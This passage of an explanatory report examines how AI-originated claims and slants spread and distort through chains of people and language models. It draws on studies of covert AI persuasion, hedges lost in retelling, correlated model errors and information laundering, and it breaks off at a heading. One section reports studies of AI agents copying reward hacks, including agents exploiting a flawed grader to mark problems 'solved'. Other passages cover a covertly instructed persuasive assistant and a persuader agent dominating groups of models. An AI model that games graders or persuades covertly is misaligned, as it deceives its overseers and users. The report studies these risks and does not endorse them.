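In all these persuasion experiments, the researchers made sure that the subject came up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a subject comes up only if the conversation leads to it. They built an AI assistant with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other users had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

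The eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. The one overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to changes in support of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Even with thousands of participants, the covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

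One reason is that the assistant rarely had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the covert group never encountered the subject. This was even though the researchers chose a topic that touches on work and money, and added an economics story and suggested conversation topics to the app when exposure proved low.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. Among users who received at least one covert argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 SD. The arguments were short, with a median of 54 words in a covert conversation compared with 212 in the overt one. They could also be weeks old by the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the overt effect immediately. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening in the last day before the survey, the estimate for those who received an argument was 0.14 SD. That group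 wasn't a random sample, so the higher estimate only hints that some of the effect of older arguments had worn off.

These results make it seem less likely that a company could quietly shift the opinions of millions by changing one instruction. The company can't make its users talk about politics, and if its assistant pushes harder, more of them will notice. Even with this restrained version, users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. Outsiders could also detect such a change by regularly asking the assistant the same questions. But Velez and colleagues caution that an effect this small could still matter in a close election, and that an assistant drawing on biased sources might have a larger one.

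### What the field experiment leaves untested

Velez and colleagues measured opinions about a policy, so their result provides little evidence about factual claims. The West Midlands officers could accept that Maccabi had played West Ham without first giving up another belief. Wu and colleagues found that people changed their views more on factual claims than on opinions (15.4 points compared with 10.9), though the AI's facts were correct in their experiment.

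It also doesn't cover unfamiliar subjects. The covert assistant nearly always argued against a view the user already held, whereas an analyst who opens a file on a footbridge may have no view of it. Wu and colleagues found that people who began unsure changed their views more. The shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' study probably had no settled opinion of most of the books, and the covert chatbot influenced them considerably.

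The most important gap in the evidence concerns people who have to write a report. Hidden persuasion failed in the field largely because the subject so seldom came up, but someone writing a report asks about its subject throughout. The nearest evidence comes from a side experiment that Velez and colleagues ran before the main one. They assigned users a topic, much as an employer would, paying them to discuss social media with the assistant, which had instructions either to present it favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved views by 0.168 SD, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later.

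Even that experiment measured only what people thought. An analyst can pass on a claim without being persuaded of anything, because she takes it to be somebody else's finding. The analyst in the footbridge example could copy "inspectors recommended closure" into her memo without having an opinion on whether the bridge should close, and surveys of her attitudes before and after would show no change.

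## What retelling keeps and what it removes

The analyst's memo about the footbridge is only the first retelling. Her director may summarize it for the county's councillors, a press officer may summarize the director's note, and either may ask an AI assistant to write the summary. Psychologists study such sequences with a *transmission chain*, an experiment in which each participant receives only the previous participant's version and passes on their own. Researchers can then compare the versions to see what was lost and at which step.

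The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the method known in 1932 with stories and drawings that people reproduced from memory. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman used it in the 1940s to study rumours. In both cases the material became simpler as people passed it on. The procedure has changed little since. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, an experimenter told the first participant a short passage, and the participant practised retelling it alone before meeting the next person.

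A message can have a growing effect even as it loses content. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015), people passed messages about risks from one to the next. The details gradually disappeared, while people's sense of danger spread and grew.

Researchers now run the same kind of experiment with language models in place of people. Bartlett's participants had to remember the story, but a model has the whole text in its input. Any omissions in its version therefore come from rewriting rather than forgetting.

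### A hundred relays

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote a 195-word news article about a plan by the fictional city of Riverside to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. They marked 26 items in the article, including names, dates, a council vote, percentages, quotations and hedges. They gave it to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". A fresh copy of the model received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 100 relays. The researchers ran the whole chain 100 times.

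On average, 8.8 of the 26 items remained. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 relays, after which the number of items stayed fairly steady. By the end, the text had shrunk to about 50 words, because the model mostly deleted details without replacing them.

The name of the city survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities usually did. Dates survived 35% of the time and the vote count 30%. Percentages, quotations, hedges and the claims made by people in the story each survived less than a quarter of the time. Half the hedges disappeared within one relay. In the original, a councilman who voted against the project says the budget is likely to increase, and points to an earlier project that overspent by 40%. A typical final version would still report the $4.7 million, but probably not his doubts about the budget.

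The items that disappeared fastest would be at risk even in an office, where a document passes through far fewer than a hundred assistants. The invented West Ham match reached Birmingham's advisory group in only three steps. But the researchers asked the model for the important parts, so some deletion was what they had requested. They tested only one model and never told it to keep the qualifications.

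Losing hedges doesn't always make a text more confident overall. In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, ranging from one that called the benefits "speculative" to one that called them "mathematical fact". The originals scored from 2.4 to 7.2 on a 10-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 relays, all ten scored close to 4.4, so the cautious versions had become firmer and the most assertive ones milder. This is arguably worse than a general rise in confidence, because a careful finding loses its warning while a wild claim starts to sound reasonable. Ghafouri and Ferrara scored the texts only at every tenth relay, so it is unclear how much of this happens in the first two or three.

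Retelling also tended to remove disagreement. The final versions of a text that set out three views on data privacy kept fewer than one of those views on average, and only 59% still acknowledged any trade-off. The model tended to turn "some people think" into a list of factors to consider, which no longer shows that people disagree. When a text contained competing arguments, the more persuasive ones were more likely to survive, with no consistent preference for either political side.

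Social media posts that expressed anxiety about a new job still did so in 96% of chains after 100 relays. When the researchers then asked the model to rewrite the result for a human reader, the figure fell to 27%, and most of the posts sounded hopeful. Human chains, by contrast, made people more worried about risks. The two experiments used very different material, but a warning that passes through an assistant may well arrive sounding less urgent.

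### One sentence over four retellings

The following example is an invented illustration of how a hedged claim with a source can become a flat assertion.

| Version | Sentence | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Inspector Hale's 2019 report suggests that the hairline crack might widen in very cold winters, and advises measuring it once a year. | |
| First retelling | A 2019 inspection report suggests that the crack might widen in cold winters, and advises regular checks. | The inspector's name, the size of the crack |
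| Second | Inspectors have warned that the crack could widen. | The date, the winters, the advice |
| Third | According to inspectors, the crack is widening. | The doubt |
| Fourth | The bridge has a widening crack. | The inspectors |

Each version resembles the one before it, so someone comparing them pair by pair might object only to the third retelling. The original advice was to measure the crack, but a reader of the last version would have no reason to ask whether anyone had done so.

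### What people do to a source

The model in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains mostly deleted attributions, but people often change them. Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020), in *It happened to a friend of a friend*, gave participants invented rumours, such as one about a bear that had escaped from a zoo, and asked them to warn their best friend. If a friend had told them, "A friend, whose father works at the zoo, told me," an accurate retelling would credit a friend of a friend. Most participants instead left out a link and credited the rumour to a friend, or to a friend with a relevant connection, as if they had heard it from that person directly. The researchers call this *source shortening*. If every teller does it, the expert always seems two steps away, however far the rumour has travelled.

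A rumour is more believable when the chain of people it came through is shortened. In one experiment, 501 people rated how sure they were that a rumour was true, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.11 when the friend telling it had heard it from someone with a relevant connection, and 3.33 when there was one more person between the friend and that source. A repeat of the experiment found a smaller difference of about half a point. People were also more willing to share rumours when the chain was shortened.

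The analyst in the footbridge example shortens her source in the same way when she credits the inspectors but not the assistant, which introduced the error.

Altay and colleagues also used their results to model longer chains of retelling. When each person hears a rumour only once, people eventually replace the impressive source with "a friend told me". When people hear it from several others, the impressive source can last indefinitely. So repetition preserves a source whether or not it is real, which makes circular reporting harder to spot.

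### What the last reader can still judge

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested how relayed text affects readers, using about 200 people for each kind of text. Some read an original, and others read a version that had been relayed 100 times and then rewritten for people. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Most readers of the relayed version still knew the cost and the level of public support, but only 1% could identify the councilman who had voted against the project. Readers of the relayed version noticed that it told them less, but they supported the project about as much as readers of the original did.

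For the paragraphs on sweeteners, readers found the relayed versions more credible. The hedged text's rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 out of 7, and the assertive text's from 3.42 to 4.31. Readers were also one point more willing to share the relayed version of the hedged text, which would help it spread further. Some of this preference may be due to the originals, which the researchers wrote to sound unusually timid or unusually sure. Because the recall and credibility results come from different texts, they don't show that readers trusted a text more while learning less from it.

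Readers at the end of a chain need hedges to judge how far to rely on a claim, attributions to know whom to ask, and quotations to check the wording. In these chains, all three tended to disappear before the basic facts of the story did. The director who reads "the bridge has a widening crack" can't tell whether the original had no caveat or somebody removed one. Asking an assistant to put the caveats back doesn't help if it has only the latest version. At the end of the library chain, the researchers asked for a version for human readers, but the number of surviving items hardly changed.

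### Why chains drift towards what their members already believe

Deletion shortens a message, but retelling can also change its meaning. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out the mathematics of this for languages, which people learn from earlier learners. The same reasoning applies to beliefs that people pass along a chain.

Each member of the chain begins with a *prior*, the probability they give each hypothesis before hearing anything. When they receive a message, they use Bayes's rule to combine the prior with how likely the message would be under each hypothesis. The result is the *posterior*, their updated probabilities. They then adopt one hypothesis at random, each with its posterior probability, so a hypothesis they consider 70% likely has a 70% chance of being adopted. They write a message based on that hypothesis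 for the next member.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that, in a long enough chain, the probability that a member adopts a hypothesis approaches its prior probability, whatever the first message was. To see why, suppose one member already holds each hypothesis *h* with its prior probability *p(h)*. That member will then send each message *d* with exactly the probability *p(d)* that the next member expected before reading anything. Averaging the next member's posterior over all possible messages gives back the prior:

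Σ *p(h | d) p(d)* = *p(h)*, where the sum runs over all messages *d*

Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. It gets there from any starting point, by a standard result about sequences in which each step depends only on the previous one.

Suppose five officials start out 80% sure that a bridge is dangerous. Each reads a note that calls the bridge safe or dangerous, forms a view, and writes a note for the next official. A note matches its writer's view nine times out of ten. The table shows the chance that each official concludes the bridge is dangerous.

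| Official | If the first note said "safe" | If the first note said "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 31% | 97% |
| Second | 54% | 89% |
| Third | 66% | 85% |
| Fourth | 73% | 83% |
| Fifth | 76% | 81% |

The first note influences the first official a lot and the fifth very little, even though each official in the chain weighs the note correctly. Cooke attributed the errors of West Midlands Police to confirmation bias, but a group with a shared belief can return to that belief even when every member reasons well.

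The result assumes that all members have the same prior and follow the same rules, and that each sees only the previous member's message. It also assumes that they choose hypotheses in proportion to the posterior. If they always pick the most probable hypothesis instead, the outcome also depends on the quality of the messages. In the example, each official would then believe the note, and the chain would settle at 50%. Finally, the result assumes that no belief is a "sink", one that every later member keeps once somebody has adopted it. Copying and pasting can create a sink because it passes a sentence on unchanged. An official who opens the inspection file also breaks the assumptions, but more usefully, by bringing in evidence from outside the chain.

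A hundred copies of one model given the same instruction come closer to these assumptions than most groups of people do. The scores of the ten paragraphs on sweeteners changed much as the theorem would predict if the model's default score were about 4.4. But the most assertive originals still ended with slightly higher scores than the most hedged ones, and nobody has shown that a language model selects words in the way the theorem requires. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the direction of the drift than for its speed or exact end point.

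### Chains that mix people and machines

If a chain of people returns to what its members already believe, a single contribution from a machine shouldn't last long. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a game in which players choose a route through a network and win or lose points on each move. People tend to avoid routes with a large loss early on, even when bigger gains follow. Each of the 177 participants saw the previous player's route before choosing their own. In half of the chains, the second of the eight players was an algorithm with the opposite tendency.

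On networks where caution lowered people's scores, the player immediately after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than they would have in an all-human chain. The next player gained about 13 points, which could have been chance, and later players gained nothing. Participants copied the algorithm's moves less often than equally successful human moves. They didn't know which players were human, so distrust of machines can't explain this. Even in all-human chains, participants were less likely to copy routes with large losses.

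A later experiment with a similar game had the opposite result. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three players in the first generation were machines, which introduced a strategy of accepting early losses to reach larger rewards. All later players were human. In nine of these 15 populations, people were still using the strategy in the last generation. Only one of the 600 participants in the all-human populations discovered it.

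The main difference is probably that players in the later experiment could compare five predecessors' scores and choose which player to learn from, and 87% chose the highest scorer. The researchers conclude that a machine's strategy can last if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works better.

Claims in official reports rarely meet the last condition, because they don't come with a score. A correct but unwelcome finding from an AI assistant may therefore be dropped after a reader or two, while an error that fits what readers already think should last longer, as the claims about Amsterdam did on their way to Parliament. This is an inference from how people treated a machine that didn't share their bias, since neither experiment tested one that did.

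In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied chains that planned a short story, drafted it, and then reviewed and revised it twice. A person or GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, handled each stage. The researchers scored how much the finished stories differed from others written to the same prompt (higher scores mean more variety). All-human chains scored 0.53 and all-AI chains 0.19. When a person wrote only the plan, the score was 0.36. When a person wrote only the draft, it was 0.28, although the drafts in both conditions had been about equally varied. A person's ideas therefore survived the AI's revisions better as a plan than as a draft.

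The AI's contributions lasted too. When people made the final revisions to stories that the AI had planned, drafted and reviewed, the score was 0.40, well above that of the all-AI chains but still below that of the all-human ones.

The AI in the story chains mainly paraphrased and added detail, while people were more likely to remove or change parts of the story. In the library chains, the AI deleted most of what it received. The instructions probably account for much of this difference, since Li and colleagues asked for a more creative story and Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts. An analyst may therefore keep a caveat if she asks an assistant to polish a paragraph but lose it if she asks for a summary, though neither experiment compared the two requests on the same text.

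## When influence fades and when it grows over several hops

A claim's total effect grows or dies out as people pass it on, depending on how much of it survives each hop and how many people each intermediary tells.

### A basic model

Let *d* be the effect on the AI's direct reader, *r* the retention and *k* the fan-out. The effect on each person at hop *h* is *d* × *r*ʰ⁻¹. There are *k*ʰ⁻¹ people at that hop, so the total effect there is *d* × (*kr*)ʰ⁻¹. If *kr* is below 1, each hop adds less than the one before, and the sum over all hops approaches *d* / (1 − *kr*).

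For example, let *d* be 0.36 SD, the shift that Velez and colleagues measured after one conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot. Assume that 30% of an effect survives each hop and that each person tells two others. These two figures are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

| Hop | People | Effect per person (SD) | Combined effect at this hop | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
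| 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.108 | 0.216 | 0.576 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.032 | 0.130 | 0.706 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.783 |
| All hops | | | | 0.9 |

By the third hop, the change in each person is too small for most surveys to detect, but the changes over all hops add up to 2.5 times the change in the direct reader. If each person told four others instead of two, *kr* would be 1.2, and every hop would add more than the last until there were no new people left to tell.

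The model assumes that retention and fan-out stay the same from hop to hop, that nobody hears the claim twice, and that nobody influences the person they heard it from. These assumptions often don't hold in real chains.

### Evidence from voting experiments

Some of the best measurements of how influence spreads between people come from campaigns to raise turnout, because public records show who voted. *Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008) describes two experiments in which canvassers visited homes with two registered voters. Whoever answered the door heard either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, an appeal to recycle. Nickerson compared turnout among the people who had not come to the door and found that about 60% of the effect had passed to them. The effect may not spread beyond the household. *How voter mobilization from short text messages travels* (Dahlgaard et al.) cites a study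 of mailings by Sinclair and colleagues that found similar effects within households but no evidence of effects between households.

Online, one person can reach more people. Bond et al. (2012), in *A 61 million person experiment in social influence political mobilization*, tested election-day messages on Facebook during the 2010 congressional elections. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. Most users saw a banner with a reminder to vote, a button to tell friends they had voted, and a list of friends who had already voted. Most could also see posts about friends who had used the banner. Together, the banner and posts raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points. Each close friend who received the banner raised a person's turnout by a further 0.10 points, and users had about five close friends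 on average. For every person the messages persuaded directly, about two more voted because of a friend (5 × 0.10 / 0.24 ≈ 2).

In the basic model, retention was about 0.42 and fan-out was five, so *kr* was about 2. It can't stay that high at every hop, because a few reminders would then be enough to get the whole country to vote. The estimate covers only the step from a user to close friends, and it is imprecise, since the direct effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.44 percentage points. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, told National Geographic's *A 61 million person experiment on Facebook* that effects as small as those in the 2010 experiment sounded "like zero to me".

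The experiments support the idea that effects on friends can add up to more than the direct effect, and that close relationships matter most. But they measured voting, whereas people have to remember, reword or copy an AI's claim to pass it on. A friend may vote simply because the subject came up. A memo can go word for word to hundreds of strangers, so both its retention and its fan-out could be much higher than in these experiments. It could also stop with the first reader because nobody thinks it worth repeating. The voting results are therefore a poor guide to how far a false claim about a bridge would spread.

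### Why lost information doesn't mean lost influence

Information theory sets a limit on what a chain can preserve. Suppose somebody writes a memo *Y* from a file *X*, and somebody else writes a note *Z* using only the memo. The *data processing inequality* states that

*I(X; Z)* ≤ *I(X; Y)*

Here *I* is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, usually in bits. A reader can't learn more about the file from the note than from the memo. The limit no longer applies to someone who opens the file, because they get information by another route.

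The imagined chain of five officials who pass notes about a bridge stays within this limit. The first note's effect on each official is about 53% of its effect on the one before, so retention is constant, as the basic model assumes.

But the inequality doesn't limit the consequences of a message. A forty-page inspection file contains many thousands of bits, while the answer to "should we close the bridge?" is one bit. The director can still close the bridge if that answer is the only part of the file that reaches them.

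### Retention in the Taiwan experiment

Hsu and colleagues measured how much influence survives each hop in their experiment on Taiwan's recall campaigns. They arranged three language models in a chain and showed the ten social media comments only to the first. Each later model read the same official evidence and the previous model's verdict and reasons. For comparison, they ran matching chains in which no model saw the comments.

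On the scale from −1 to +1, the pro-recall comments shifted the first model's verdict by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078. The second model thus retained 61% of the first's shift, and the third retained 74% of the second's. If retention had stayed at 61%, the third model's shift would have been about 0.065. Comments against recall produced smaller shifts in the other direction, of 0.066, 0.058 and 0.047, so retention was 88% and then 81%. Some of this variation may be due to chance, but no single retention figure fits both sets well.

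The shifts seem to have shrunk because the later models showed *re-anchoring*, a receiver's partial return from an inherited view to the view its own evidence supports. The researchers had already recorded the verdict each model reached from the official evidence alone. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the inherited verdict differed from the receiving model's own. In those cases, the receiving model changed the inherited verdict 42% of the time and moved, on average, 24% of the way back to its own. Corrections were larger when the disagreement was larger.

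Models copied the exact verdict they inherited 76% of the time when it came from the same model and 53% of the time when it came from a different one. Asking an assistant to review its own earlier conclusion may therefore be a weaker check than asking another assistant, if both have the evidence.

Most of the remaining influence passed through the written reasons. When a model received the previous verdict, confidence score and reasons, later verdicts were 0.097 higher than the official evidence alone would have produced. The difference was 0.067 with the reasons alone and 0.021 with only the verdict and confidence score. The reasons may have stated a conclusion, so it is unclear how much of this effect was due to argument and how much to tone. The reasons rarely repeated the comments' claims, so an auditor searching for those claims would find almost nothing, even though deleting the reasons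 would remove most of the effect on later models.

Showing the comments to all three models increased the shift in the later verdicts by 0.032. The effect still weakened along the chain, but by a smaller amount. Three hops are too few to tell whether it would eventually disappear.

### Values that survive a chain

In another experiment, an AI's slant barely weakened as it passed down a chain of models. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) used three copies of a small language model to write opinion pieces. A planner produced an outline, a drafter turned it into an article, and a reviser polished the article. In half the runs, the researchers told only the planner to hold a value strongly, either national security or detachment from worldly concerns. Another model rated each text from 1 to 7 on how strongly it endorsed the value.

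Without the instruction, texts scored 3 for detachment and 4 for national security at every stage. With it, outlines and drafts scored 7 for both values, and finished articles scored 7 for national security and averaged 6.89 for detachment. One outline on meaningful careers recommended "detachment from materialistic concerns", and the phrase remained in the finished article.

The contrast with Taiwan probably arises partly because the drafter and reviser had no independent evidence. They worked only from a topic and the text they received, and the reviser's instructions ruled out new claims, whereas Hsu and colleagues gave every model a large body of official evidence and told it to form its own judgement. Some weakening could also have gone undetected because 7 was the top of the rating scale. Liu and colleagues also chose two values that models had picked up especially easily in their earlier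 tests.

In those tests, a model saw answers from five other agents, and the researchers measured how far its answer moved for each point of change in the others' average. For detachment, the answer moved 0.99 points, so the model followed the group almost completely, but for some other values it moved much less. When the researchers planted values in the first layer of a larger network, one with a score of 0.98 persisted through later layers, while one with a score of 0.28 quickly faded.

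The agents in that network had no outside evidence either, so evidence can't be the only thing weakening an inherited view. A model's own default can also pull it away from that view, much as prior beliefs do in Griffiths and Kalish's mathematics. Neither study ran the same chain with and without evidence for the later models, which would be needed to separate the two causes. For now, it is unsafe to count each extra reviewer as a check, because someone who receives only a draft can improve the wording but has little to compare its claims with.

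### When influence runs in both directions

Colleagues also influence the people who influenced them. The *Friedkin–Johnsen model*, which sociologists developed to describe how groups form opinions, allows for this. Each person repeatedly updates their opinion as follows:

new opinion = *s* × starting opinion + (1 − *s*) × average opinion of the people they listen to

The weight *s* is the person's stubbornness. Opinions usually settle down eventually, but people need not end up agreeing.

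Suppose five colleagues think a bridge should stay open, which counts as 0, and an adviser who never changes position thinks it should close, which counts as 1. Each colleague has a stubbornness of 0.2 and listens equally to the adviser and the other four. After one round, each colleague's opinion is 0.16. They then hear one another's changed opinions as well as the adviser's, and eventually settle at 0.44. This value comes from the basic model's formula, 0.16 / (1 − 0.64), where 0.64 is the total weight each colleague gives to the other four. With a stubbornness of 0.5, they would settle at 0.17. With no stubbornness, they would all end up agreeing with the adviser.

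Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* that this model closely matches how groups of language models change their answers, and that a single agent can dominate a group if it is stubborn and persuasive enough. Groups resist such an agent better when they have more honest agents, when those agents are more stubborn, or when they trust a possible attacker less. But stubborn agents also have more trouble agreeing, so the researchers propose adjusting trust during the discussion.

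More connections don't always help a persuader. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations in which language models exchanged posts for ten rounds, and one or two were assigned to promote a position. In the densest of the five networks, 22–52% of agents moved towards a lone persuader, depending on the model, compared with 69–83% in the sparser networks. When two persuaders competed, a larger share of agents moved towards the first in the densest network than in the sparser ones. Agents' starting opinions depended on their place in the network, so density may not fully explain these differences.

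The simulations also separated persuaders' posts from posts by other agents who passed on the same position without being instructed to persuade anyone. When two persuaders competed, direct posts from the one opposing the policy were associated with a total shift of 0.22 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and relayed posts with a further 0.015 to 0.053. These associations do not prove that the posts caused the shifts, and the pattern was inconsistent with only one persuader. As in the Taiwan experiment, the shifts were hard to detect from the text, since only 0.18% of agents' messages announced a reversal of opinion.

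### Behaviour that spreads by example

Cheating can spread among AI agents when one agent's work shows others how to do it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by writing code the instructions forbade. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

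The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so some of the early cheating probably started elsewhere. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test.

An opinion may weaken as agents pass it on, but a cheat that passes a test still passes it after many copies. Agents can therefore keep using the cheat at a high rate as long as each new agent faces the same test. Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better, and kept cheating in the networks at 12% after three rounds.

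Much of the effect disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. Fresh agents that received only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. The results varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

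A shared archive can spread a cheat faster than passing it from neighbour to neighbour, because anything placed in the archive can reach the whole group. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes a Google DeepMind report on 100 agents working on 71 mathematical problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the remaining 34.

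### One AI that edits many people's messages

An AI that edits every message can renew its influence at each hop. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to this situation by having the AI move each message part of the way towards a fixed opinion. They compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone in the network.

Let *B* be the average tilt the AI would add if it edited everyone's original opinion once, and let *m* be the share of a writer's opinion that survives an edit. If everyone has the same stubbornness *s* and the network is balanced, so that each person gives and receives the same total influence, the average opinion eventually shifts by

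*B* × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *m*(1 − *s*))

If 90% of an opinion survives each edit and stubbornness is 0.1, the final shift is about 4.7 times the one-off tilt. If stubbornness is 0.5, the final shift is 0.9 times the tilt, so the network no longer amplifies it. The result has the same form as the total in the basic model because a fraction *m*(1 − *s*) of the accumulated shift survives each round, and the AI then adds a little more.

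The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the tilt they had measured when a model edited posts about abortion. With 60% of users relying on the AI for their posts, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off tilt, the largest ratio in any setting they tried. The users' opinions and stubbornness were simulated, so the result shows that a small bias could grow a great deal without anyone intending it, but not that this has happened on a real platform.

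The eight-week campaign that Velez and colleagues tested had little effect, partly because its subject rarely came up. An editing tool wouldn't have this limitation because it would act whenever someone used it to write about the subject. But real users might stop relying on the tool or learn to discount its tone, which the simulated users never did.

### Why agreement between advisers can mislead

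A claim's total effect depends on how many people it reaches and how many people each recipient hears it from. Suppose the director has no opinion about the bridge and receives three memos calling it dangerous, from analysts who are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, each memo multiplies the odds of danger by four, so the combined odds are 64 to 1, or over 98%. If all three analysts copied one assistant's summary, the combined odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. A director who doesn't know about the copying may still feel 98% sure, misled by circular reporting.

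Even different models are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences related to each other, for instance whether one contradicted the other. To estimate how many independent votes such a panel is worth, Kohli used a standard formula, in which *n* is the number of judges and *c* is the average correlation between their errors:

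effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

Nine models used as judges, with a correlation of 0.391, are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

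Models often make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of questions at least one model gave the right answer.

A modest correlation between advisers' errors makes it much more likely that they will all be wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. In the simulation, a correlation of 0.2 raised that to about once in 2,000, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to about once in 67.

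It is unclear how much using models from different companies helps when comparing answers to catch mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer were more likely to share errors, but so were more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same one. As models become more accurate, their remaining mistakes may therefore be harder to catch by comparing answers.

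Many users of one model are even less independent of each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 copies of a model started building a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Copies working for different people would receive different background information, which should make their answers more varied, but most of that variety disappears when analysts give the same assistant the same file and ask much the same question.

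Rewriting hides the common source. If three analysts each put the same summary into their own words, their memos look like separate pieces of work, which could make the claim more persuasive. In Liu and colleagues' tests, varied answers that leaned the same way influenced a model more than near-identical ones did. People may not respond the same way, but a director would more easily notice the shared source if the three paragraphs were identical.

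False agreement can also outweigh one person's real evidence. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The shared facts favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. With most models, the majority chose correctly in only 17–36% of runs, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups using the strongest model did so about 85% of the time. An analyst who had opened the inspection file could face the same difficulty in a meeting with three colleagues who had read the assistant's summary.

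## How intelligence services pass claims through people who do not know the source

Intelligence services try to create false agreement by feeding a claim to people who seem unconnected. They want its audience to hear it from several sources, none visibly linked to the service. Passing a claim through intermediaries to hide its origin and make it more credible is called *information laundering*.

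### Placement, layering and integration

The term "information laundering" comes from money laundering, in which criminals move money through a series of accounts until it looks like honest income. In *Information Laundering in the Nordic-Baltic Region* (2020), written for a NATO research centre, Carrasco Rodríguez traced 32 cases involving Russian state media, four in each of eight countries. She divides the process into three stages.

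In *placement*, someone takes information from its original source and distorts it for the first time. In *layering*, a network of intermediaries translates it, gives it new headlines and cites it, which distorts it further and puts more names between the reader and the source. In *integration*, legitimate media or ordinary social media users accept the result, and it enters public debate. If a building firm wanted the county to close a footbridge, a post on a fake engineers' blog would be placement, articles on other sites citing the blog would be layering, and a local newspaper's report of "growing concern" would be integration.

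Carrasco Rodríguez identified 570 outlets and people who took part in the 32 cases. Some were Russian state media, and others regularly repeated Russian material. She calls another group "accidental actors" because they carried such material only occasionally, for reasons she could not establish. This group included mainstream newspapers such as Denmark's Jyllands-Posten and Estonia's Postimees.

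Outright fabrication was rare compared with other techniques. In her judgement, the hardest combination to expose is real facts in a misleading context, with citations that seem to support the result. An article might report a NATO exercise fairly accurately, then end with an unrelated paragraph that makes the alliance look like a threat. A reader who checked the facts would find most of them correct, as they would in a slanted summary by an AI assistant.

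The study covers only cases that involved Russian state media and a network of intermediaries, so it shows how information laundering works but not how common it is. It also didn't measure whether readers believed the stories. In some cases a local outlet distorted a story first and Russian media exploited it later, so a distorted story can appear in the local press without an intelligence service placing it there.

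### What makes a good unwitting intermediary

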